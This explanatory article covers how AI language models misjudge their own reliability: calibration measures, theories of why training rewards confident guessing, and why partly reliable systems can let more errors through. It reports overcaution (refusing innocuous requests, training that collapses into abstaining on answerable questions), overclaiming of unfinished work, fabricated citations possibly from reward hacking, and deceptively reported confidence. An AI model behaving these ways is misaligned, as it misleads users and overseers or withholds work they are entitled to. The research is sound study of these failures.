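# The risks of capable AI that misjudges its own limits

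## What it means for an AI system to misjudge its limits

An AI system misjudges its limits when its confidence in an answer or action does not match the likelihood of success. The problem is most acute with large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. The same model will draft a letter, summarise a case file and answer a question about football. It does some of these tasks very well and others badly, but its prose is equally fluent in all of them. Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a false statement that a model presents as fact.

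In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, mainly on the advice of West Midlands Police. When the group met again on 24 October, the police gave it a paper that mentioned a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that had never taken place. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of a UK House of Commons inquiry, the reference came from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. The chief constable twice told the inquiry that AI had played no part, and then wrote to correct himself.

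The group had announced the ban a week before the date on the paper, so the invented match cannot explain the decision. A police letter of 10 October, sent before the ban, also contained questionable claims, some of them from an AI search. The committee did not print Copilot's answer, which may have included a caveat that the officers left out. Either way, a false statement from Copilot ended up in an official paper, and the committee found that the force had not done "even basic due diligence" on its information.

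### Capability, self-assessment and what users know

Copilot's invented match in Birmingham was a failure of capability, which is how much of the work a system gets right. If Copilot gave the match without a warning, it also failed in self-assessment, because a system that could tell solid recall from guesswork would have flagged the match or reported that it had found none. The officers also erred by treating the output as a finding. They either did not know that Copilot could invent a match or did not act on that knowledge.

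To say that a model "knows" something about itself means that its confidence is higher where it succeeds and lower where it fails, and that people can measure this confidence. This definition doesn't require a theory of machine minds. The measurement can use the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, or its stated confidence, which is the number or phrase it gives when asked how likely it is to be right.

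A model can perform a task well and still misjudge how likely its answers are to be right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) compared accuracy with how well confidence matched accuracy across the many tasks of BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, and found no noticeable correlation between the two. Larger models did better on both measures, but a high score on a given task didn't show whether the model's confidence on that task was reliable.

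Even when capability stays the same, it matters a great deal whether people can predict an AI system's failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code terminal. Suppose a customer service agent fails on one request in five. If the failures are always refund requests, staff can handle refunds themselves and leave the rest to the agent. If the failures can occur on any type of request, staff must check everything or accept the losses, even though the agent's accuracy is the same. Across 14 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of releases, while reliability, which includes this kind of predictability, improved only modestly.

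Users who know a system's weaknesses can sometimes make up for its complete lack of self-assessment. A simple spelling checker gives no confidence estimates, but it does little harm because most writers have learned that it misses "form" typed in place of "from". An accurate warning, however, doesn't help a person who never sees it or has stopped reading such warnings. Overreliance means accepting a system's wrong output when checking it or using one's own judgement would have led to a better result. Automation bias is the wider tendency to follow an automated system and overlook evidence against it, and people often do follow wrong advice from AI.

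### Why the risk moves with the task

How much misjudgement matters depends on the tasks people give the system. Every system has a competence boundary between the tasks it does reliably and those it does not, and misjudgement causes harm on tasks near or beyond that boundary.

METR, a research group that tests AI agents, gives some idea of the boundary's shape for software work in its running series of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly by paying professionals to do them. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success against human working time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

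On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, rather than having even odds on each task. A user therefore can't tell from a task's length which group it falls into. Limits also differ between kinds of work, and METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across the economy.

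Models have improved quickly since then. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks are no longer long enough. A model with a longer horizon still has a range of tasks at which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, but those tasks are longer. Using a new model only for last year's tasks would be less risky, but people usually adopt a better model to give it harder work. A user who hopes to stop checking the work also needs a horizon based on a success rate much higher than 50%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

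### Honest error, deception, and errors in both directions

A model that gives a wrong answer with 95% confidence may have made an honest misjudgement, because its own estimate of success was too high and it reported that estimate accurately. It may also have been deceptive, reporting high confidence when its own estimate was low. A reader who sees only the output cannot tell which has happened, but the two faults need different remedies. Better calibration corrects an honest misjudgement, but a deceptive model could have accurate estimates and still conceal them. There are also cases in between, where a signal inside the model and the model's text disagree unintentionally.

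The Birmingham inquiry had to make a similar distinction about a person. The chief constable's statements about AI were false, but the Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. It criticised him for not having found out. AI researchers use "honesty" more loosely. Kadavath and colleagues use it to cover calibration and self-knowledge as well as the absence of deception, so by their definition a badly calibrated model falls short of honesty even if it deceives nobody.

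A system can also misjudge itself in either direction. It overclaims when it presents a guess as fact or an unfinished job as done, and it underclaims when it hedges or refuses where it would have succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes both: GPT-4 could be confidently wrong and fail to double-check its work, and safety training could make a model refuse innocuous requests or hedge too much. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more recent models were overconfident on average but underconfident on easy sets of questions. Underclaiming is a problem too, because when every answer carries a warning, the user can't tell which answers to doubt.

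### Measuring confidence with two invented systems

Researchers have several measures of how well a system judges its limits, and these measures can disagree. Suppose two systems attempt the same 100 tasks and each gets 70 right. System A gives every answer a confidence of 70%. System B gives 99% to each of its 70 right answers and 90% to each of its 30 wrong ones.

| Measure | System A | System B |
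|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 96.3% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 26.3 points |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0.277 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.243 |

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. System A is perfectly calibrated. Overconfidence is average confidence minus success rate, in percentage points. Because it is averaged over all tasks, a system that is too confident on hard tasks and not confident enough on easy ones can score zero.

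Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this cancelling out. It groups answers by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. With one group for each confidence value B gives, its ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.277. Because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, it cannot show whether a system is too sure or not sure enough, so Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence. ECE also depends on how answers are grouped. Michael and colleagues use bands ten points wide, which would put B's 90% and 99% answers in the same band, mixing its right and wrong answers and giving an ECE of 0.263. Figures from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable.

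Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If each right answer is paired with each wrong answer, here making 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. System B gives the right answer higher confidence in every pair and scores 1. System A gives both answers the same confidence in every pair and scores 0.5, which is chance. AUROC depends only on how the confidences rank, so B would still score 1 if it gave 2% to its successes and 1% to its failures.

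The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. For A it is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and for B it is 0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.243. The score responds to calibration and discrimination together, and in this example it puts A ahead. B barely beats a system that answers 50% to everything, which would score 0.25. (Rabanser and colleagues subtract both ECE and the Brier score from 1, so that in their results higher is better.)

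Suppose someone has time to check 30 of the 100 answers. System A's figure is accurate overall, since it implies 30 errors and there are 30. But the figure is the same for every answer, so the checker has to pick at random and will on average catch 9 errors and miss 21. With System B, the checker can catch all 30 errors by checking every answer rated below 95%. The same cut-off can serve as a rule for abstention, which means declining to answer or act, or handing the task to someone else, because of uncertainty. If B abstained whenever its figure was below 95%, it would make no mistakes on these tasks. A cut-off wouldn't help A, because it would let through either all of A's answers or none.

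Finding that cut-off requires a record of past answers and their outcomes, and the record may not apply to new work. A person unfamiliar with System B who sees 90% will read it as near certainty, when every answer with that number is wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues found a milder version of this. They trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. When they trained it only on trivia questions, its predictions on arithmetic had an AUROC of 0.928 but a Brier score of 0.194. When the training also covered arithmetic, code and a word-completion test, the AUROC on arithmetic rose a little, to 0.987, and the Brier score fell to 0.042. The trivia-trained model's ability to rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct had therefore mostly carried over to arithmetic, but the probabilities it gave were inaccurate. On the word-completion test, that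 model could barely rank its answers, with an AUROC of 0.606, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than if it had predicted 50% every time.

### Early findings, 2020 to 2023

The first results on language models are dated, since researchers have now tested much newer ones. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the probabilities that three models (T5, BART and GPT-2) gave their answers matched how often they were right, and its conclusion was "a relatively emphatic no". Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic got better results with models of up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. On multiple-choice questions, the largest models' probabilities matched their success rates well. The researchers also had models answer freely and then estimate the probability that their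 own answer was true. Answers that a large model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. The results depended heavily on the format of the questions. Without examples in the prompt, these self-ratings hovered near 50%, and replacing one of the lettered options in the multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and less well calibrated.

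In 2023 OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4 from before and after post-training, the stage that follows learning to predict text and shapes how a model answers and acts. Each plot compared the probabilities the model gave to options A to D, on part of a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with how often those options were right. The two agreed closely before post-training, but calibration was significantly worse afterwards. Both versions scored equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, so post-training had made the model worse at judging its own answers while leaving its capability about the same.

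Kadavath and colleagues had also seen poor calibration in a quick test of models trained on human feedback, and had largely corrected it with a single setting that made the probabilities less extreme. This suggests that those models were something like System B, with probabilities that were too high but still ranked answers usefully. GPT-4 did well in a narrower test. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested it on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which it gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at a similar probability.

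The GPT-4 figures all describe probabilities over a fixed list of options. Chatbot users do not normally see these probabilities, so the figures are weak evidence of how much confidence a model expresses in ordinary use. Later work has found the effect of post-training again. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the small open model Mistral-7B. The original and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than the third version, which was significantly miscalibrated. The third had also gone through direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs.

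## Theory: why training produces confident errors

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward models for guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026.

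### The pretraining bound

Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would make errors even if every training text were true, so false statements in the training text are not the only source of hallucination. They compare writing text with the easier job of sorting finished texts into valid ones and errors, and prove that a model that sorts badly must also make errors when it writes.

Half of the items in the sorting test are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. A base model can take the test without further training, because it has some probability of generating any given text. If that probability is above 1 divided by the number of possible errors, the text counts as valid. Otherwise it counts as an error. The result is a lower limit on the base model's own errors:

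error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid texts ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is wrong. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that land on the wrong side of the cut-off. The ratio of valid texts to errors is small when there are many ways to be wrong and few to be right. The last term, δ (delta), measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cut-off and their share of the training distribution.

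The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half of the test. An error above the cut-off is therefore less than half as likely to appear in the test as the model is to write it. Valid texts below the cut-off lead to errors less directly. If δ is small, the model gives the texts below the cut-off about as much total probability as the training distribution does. Each valid text below the cut-off has such a low probability that together they account for only a little of this total, and the rest goes to errors.

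Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's date of birth and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and every date falls below it. The right date is therefore misclassified as wrong, and because it makes up half of the test, the misclassification rate is 50%. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times in 365, also 99.7%.

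Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the texts above the cut-off too much probability overall, scaling all their probabilities down a little would improve its predictions, and training finds improvements of this kind. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, applies the bound to some extreme cases. A model that only ever outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but it puts all its probability on one sentence that is much rarer in the training text, so its δ is close to 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. A perfect copy of the training distribution also makes no errors, and it sorts almost perfectly. Real base models have learned from a finite amount of text and fall somewhere between these cases.

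### Facts that appear only once

Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur in the training data, but birthdays are arbitrary and can't be inferred from a person's name. Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler limit for such facts. The base model's error rate is at least roughly the singleton rate, which is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

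Suppose the training text contains ten birthday statements: five about Einstein, three about a film star, and one each about two people mentioned only in their obituaries. Two of the ten statements are one-offs, so the singleton rate is 20%, although half of the people appear only once. Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed connects this rate to errors. It implies that roughly 20% of further statements will concern someone new, whose birthday the model has not learned. A calibrated base model still produces dates about as often as the training text does, and nearly all of its dates for those people are wrong.

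The full theorem subtracts a term for the number of wrong answers (2/364 for birthdays), a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, and the miscalibration δ. With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 18%. With 1 million examples, the minimum is only about 8%, so the 20% figure is a rule of thumb for very large collections of text. That figure also assumes that people ask about each person in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. Users who ask mostly about obscure people would see more errors. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

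Some well-known hallucinations don't fit this pattern. Models have often invented references, even though most books and articles appear in many places, on personal web pages and in other works' reference lists, so few references should be one-offs. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Letter counting is a clearer case. In ten trials reported in the 2025 preprint, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in text before answering, spelled the word out and found the single D. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters hard unless they break the chunks up.

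The pretraining argument explains why base models make errors, but it doesn't explain overconfidence. A base model that guesses at random a birthday it never saw in training gives that date a probability of about 1/365, which is a fair estimate of the chance that it is right. But the reader sees only the date, stated like any other fact, and not the probability. Post-training could teach the model to admit that it is guessing, and Kalai and colleagues' second argument is about why this happens less than it should.

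### How scoring rewards guesses

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a chance p of being right, it scores p points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing therefore never lowers its score, and even a guess at someone's birthday with a 1-in-365 chance of being right raises it on average.

Now suppose that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the examiner chooses, while a right answer still earns 1 and abstaining 0. The average score for answering becomes

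p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t), which is positive, leaves p − t, so answering has a positive expected score only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The preprint gives it as 2, a misprint.) A coin-flip guess has an expected score of +0.5 under ordinary grading, but here it has 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2.

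Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school exams do it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the stakes, because inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. A model that can read the rule could guess freely at the acronym but decline to guess the weight limit.

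"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how common right-or-wrong grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, an AI grader rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. An admission of ignorance might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors might get 5 or 6. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some tests outside the main leaderboards do credit abstention. Still, Google and OpenAI have both published results on several of the ten.

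Kalai and colleagues also compared two older OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three columns below show how the same answers score under different penalties. The models were not told of any penalty when they answered.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
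| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini is the better model by accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.1 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that abstaining would earn nothing and that they should always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini was therefore less accurate in the ordinary test because it declined to guess, not because it knew less.

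A further experiment tested four models at or near the frontier in early 2026: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This check reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, but its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

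These comparisons show that accuracy rankings can penalise caution. The argument explains how models behave only if developers also train or choose models in ways that raise their rankings. Kalai and colleagues say developers do this, which is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. A more direct test is to change the reward during training and see how the model's behaviour changes.

### Training that rewards only success

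In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and code, the score often depends only on whether the answer passed a check. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and favours the answers that scored above the group's average. If wrong answers and abstentions both score −1, training on a group that contains only those two does not favour abstaining over answering wrongly.

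*TruthRL* (2025) compared this two-way reward with a three-way reward that scored abstaining at 0 and wrong answers at −1. The two-way reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while the three-way reward preserved a meaningful amount. *KARL* (2026) found that a two-way reward improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested models on maths problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement learning could cut refusals on these problems by more than 80%, but making unanswerable problems 10% of the training questions largely restored the refusals. These experiments support the scoring argument better than the leaderboard survey does, because the researchers changed the training and saw the behaviour change.

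Training can also raise a model's confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The model's average confidence on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A variant of expected calibration error that counts only overconfident groups of answers rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so the model was already far too confident before this training and became more so.

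One possible explanation is that a success-only reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on a correct solution, with no reward for spreading probability over alternatives. That certainty is justified on questions the model has learned to solve, but the model may be just as certain of a wrong solution to a similar new question.

This result may depend partly on the training algorithm. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to forecast yes-or-no outcomes that are partly random, and rewarded accurate probabilities. Models trained with GRPO still became highly overconfident, while those trained with two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, were well calibrated. The paper attributes the overconfidence to the way GRPO rescales scores within each group of answers. Ma and colleagues also used GRPO, so the rise in confidence they measured could come partly from that rescaling and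 not only from rewarding success.

### Raters who mark down doubt

Developers have no automatic way to check answers to most everyday requests, so they collect human judgements of which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict those judgements. The reward model then scores the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning. If raters prefer confident answers, the assistant may learn to sound confident.

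*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looked for this preference in the comparison data behind an open reward model. Hedges such as "I think it's" appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters therefore marked down hedging but did not favor emphatic certainty. The reward model trained on such data exaggerated the pattern. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. A model trained against those scores would learn to drop its hedges and make plain statements, which people read as confident.

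The bias persists in much newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model in a public ranking, by adding a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias when it attached random confidence scores to answers. Reward models systematically favoured answers with high scores.

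Models also appear more overconfident after this kind of training. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) examined four families of small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of post-training. Versions trained on preferences were 9.3 percentage points more overconfident on multiple-choice questions than versions trained only on example answers. OpenAI similarly reported that GPT-4's calibration worsened in post-training. But the stages Moon compared differ in their data as well as their method, so the comparison can't show that raters' dislike of hedging caused the difference.

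Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to isolate the effect of rewards on invented references. Across 12 versions of open models and 900 questions about court cases, science and medicine, the rate of fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Post-trained models fabricated much more when asked for citations. Naboulsi's preregistered prediction that the increase would be concentrated where the incentive to invent a source was strongest failed, both in the original 12 versions and after Naboulsi added three more. Post-trained models may invent citations because training rewarded answers that looked well sourced, or just because they are better at following instructions and so supply citations when asked. Naboulsi concludes that the reward explanation is possible but unproven, and that proving it would require changing the reward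 during training.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

The penalty rule determines when a rational test-taker should abstain. In Kalai and colleagues' own experiment, the four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a model that never answered would have scored.

Smaller models respond even less to the threshold. Moon added the open rubric to questions for 12 model versions with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, an extra line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points, when it should have increased it.

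Part of the reason could be that the models estimated their own chances poorly, so Moon also gave them the probability that a candidate answer was correct. They then only had to compare two numbers, but they averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar gap. As the stated penalty rose, models kept answering and their scores fell well below zero. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

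Developers could instead apply the penalty during training, but the model may then learn to refuse too much. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that under certain conditions a model trained this way drifts towards refusing everything. One condition is that answering every question would lose points on average, which is the situation the penalty is meant to correct. As the model learns to abstain more, it also abstains on questions it could answer, because its decisions on different questions depend on the same parameters. It then samples fewer answers and has fewer chances to learn that some of them earn points. Developers usually add a training term that pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour, but this pull weakens at the same rate.

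In one test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had within ten training steps stopped answering questions it could still solve. Its average reward meanwhile rose towards zero, so the training curve looked like progress. *KARL* also describes a collapse into abstention under fixed three-way rewards.

GRPO adds a further distortion because it rescales scores within each group of samples. Once the model mostly abstains, a group usually contains at most one answer. If that answer is wrong, the rescaling makes it discourage answering by the same amount whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. The model then learns to answer when its chance of being right is above 50%, whatever threshold the designer chose. With a penalty of 4.5 points, for example, the threshold should be 82%. Che and colleagues propose that the model always answer and state its confidence, with a cut-off applied only afterwards.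 Right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing, but their result shows that correcting the score is not enough to teach a model to abstain when it should.

### From missing facts to long tasks

When an agent works on a software fault for an hour and wrongly reports that it has fixed it, the cause usually isn't a missing fact such as someone's birthday. The pretraining bound can still formally apply, because it covers any division of outputs into valid ones and errors. If a base model can't tell working code from broken code, it will write broken code. The preprint also lists causes of error that fit hard tasks better than missing one-off facts do, such as problems no computer could solve in reasonable time and requests unlike anything in the training data. None of this predicts how the agent will rate its chance of success before it starts.

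The scoring argument applies more easily to agents. SWE-bench, one of the ten benchmarks in the survey, asks models to repair 2,294 real software problems and counts the repairs that pass the project's tests. A failed repair and an honest report of failure both score zero, so training for the pass rate gives an agent no reason to stop or to report doubt. That could explain why an agent overclaims when it hands in its work. If an agent's forecasts before a task are too high, the cause is probably something else, because the pass rate doesn't score forecasts. The agent may have a general habit of sounding assured, for instance, or lack practice at estimating its own success.

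Long tasks also fit poorly into the three categories of right, wrong and abstain. An agent may complete four of a job's five parts, or abstain at any of a hundred steps. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are deliberately simple, and their framework does not separate small errors from serious ones.

### Whether a finished product must hallucinate

The bound applies to base models, and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for those. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and the bound allows this because the program's output is very unlike the training text, which makes δ large. This kind of miscalibration is harmless. A finished assistant that says "I don't know" about every unseen birthday has a large δ,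 but its stated confidence can still match its success rate.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that every possible language model must hallucinate. One of its proofs goes through a list of all models and constructs a set of "true" answers that differs from each model's output on at least one question. Another uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop running, which no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. These proofs show that no model can answer every question correctly, but not that a model must assert falsehoods. The halting proof allows only "yes" and "no" as outputs, and the first proof would count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. If abstaining is acceptable, the counterexample of the database and calculator still holds.

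Search helps with missing facts, but when it finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess. A model may also fail to search. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. None of them searched the web, either because they had no access or because they didn't use it, and each made up a different wrong answer. Search also does little for errors of calculation or counting.

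A commercial objection is harder to answer with theory. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports an essay by Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, who argues that users want confident answers and would leave a chatbot that said "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. Xing adds that the proposed changes could greatly increase costs. The 30% figure is illustrative, not measured. Abstention rates on SimpleQA are also a poor guide to daily use, because the two OpenAI models got only about a fifth of its questions right even when told to guess.

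Open rubrics address part of Xing's objection. They don't require any fixed rate of abstention, and with the threshold at zero the model should always give its best guess. But Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold. The developer will usually have to choose a default for them, and developers have the commercial motive Xing describes. The rater data suggest this motive is real, since the people who compared answers also marked down hedging. If customers do the same, better benchmarks would remove only one of the incentives to train models that guess.

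## Theory: why partly reliable systems can do the most harm

The harm from AI errors depends on how many of them people catch, and people tend to check a system less as it becomes more reliable. If checking falls faster than the number of errors, more errors get through. A system that is right 95% of the time could then do more damage than one that is right 70% of the time or one that is almost always right. Researchers made versions of this argument about aircraft and industrial plants in the 1980s.

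### An invented example

Suppose an office gives an AI system 1,000 tasks, and a check catches 90% of the errors in the work it covers. The figures in this example are invented.

| System | Work that staff check | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% reliable | All of it | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| 95% reliable | A fifth | 50 | 9 | 41 |
| 99.5% reliable | A twentieth | 5 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
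| 95% reliable, flags 60% of its own errors | Flagged tasks and a fifth of the rest | 50 | 30.6 | 19.4 |

Staff check everything the first system produces because they know it is often wrong. The second system makes 50 errors, a sixth as many as the first, but staff check only one task in five. They never see 40 of those errors and miss one of the other ten, so 41 go uncorrected. Staff check almost none of the third system's work, but it makes only five errors.

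In the last row, the 95% system can partly detect its own errors. The tasks it flags contain 30 errors, of which staff miss 3. The other tasks contain 20 errors, and about 16 remain after staff check one task in five. In total, about 19 errors get through, which is less than half as many as without flags and fewer than with the 70% system.

Flags on correct work take up some of the staff's time. If the system also flagged 5% of its right answers, there would be about 78 flagged tasks. With the same 200 checks, staff could check all of those and about 13% of the rest, and about 21 errors would get through. Flags help only if the system flags wrong answers more often than right ones.

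### What produces the peak

The figures in the first three rows come from one formula:

errors that get through = tasks × (1 − reliability) × (1 − share checked × catch rate)

The last bracket is the share of errors that staff miss, which is 10% for the first system, 82% for the second and 95.5% for the third. The second system makes a sixth as many errors as the first, but the share missed is 8.2 times as high, so more errors get through. The third makes a tenth as many errors as the second, and the share missed can't rise much above 82% because it can't exceed 100%. This limit also restricts how reliable a system can be and still let through more errors than the first. A system that is 97% reliable makes 30 errors in 1,000 tasks, so even if staff check none of its work, it lets through no more errors than the fully checked 70% system.

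The peak also depends on the assumptions. If staff checked at least 45% of the 95% system's work, no more than 30 errors would get through and the peak would disappear. It would also disappear if checks caught less than about 86% of the errors they covered. If they caught 80%, 60 errors would get through from the first system and 42 from the second. People who are poor at spotting errors lose little protection when they stop checking. The argument therefore applies best to work that people can check well but stop checking.

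The formula also holds the number of tasks constant, and a more reliable system usually gets more work. If the office gave the 99.5% system ten times as many tasks, about 48 errors would get through, more than from the 95% system. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are very harmful, gives a similar example. If AI triples the number of applications that reach a review agency, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. If volume grows enough, total harm has no peak and keeps rising.

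Missed errors can increase even when people make sensible decisions about checking. Suppose a missed error costs as much as ten checks. A check on the 70% system's work prevents 0.27 errors on average, which is worth 2.7 checks, so checking is worthwhile. On the 95% system's work, it prevents only 0.045 errors, worth less than half a check. A sensible office would stop checking and accept all 50 errors. Its total cost would still fall, from the equivalent of 1,300 checks to 500.

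That calculation changes when errors mostly harm someone else. If the same error does as much harm to the worker as ten checks would, but as much to the employer or a customer as a hundred, each check on the 95% system prevents damage equivalent to 4.5 checks. The employer would want everything checked, while the worker would rationally check nothing. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this kind of conflict with separate payoffs for the worker and the institution. It treats checking as a matter of degree, where obvious errors take little effort to find and deeper ones take increasingly more. It concludes that abrupt shifts in behaviour are a general feature of delegation when checking takes effort.

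### Why people stop checking

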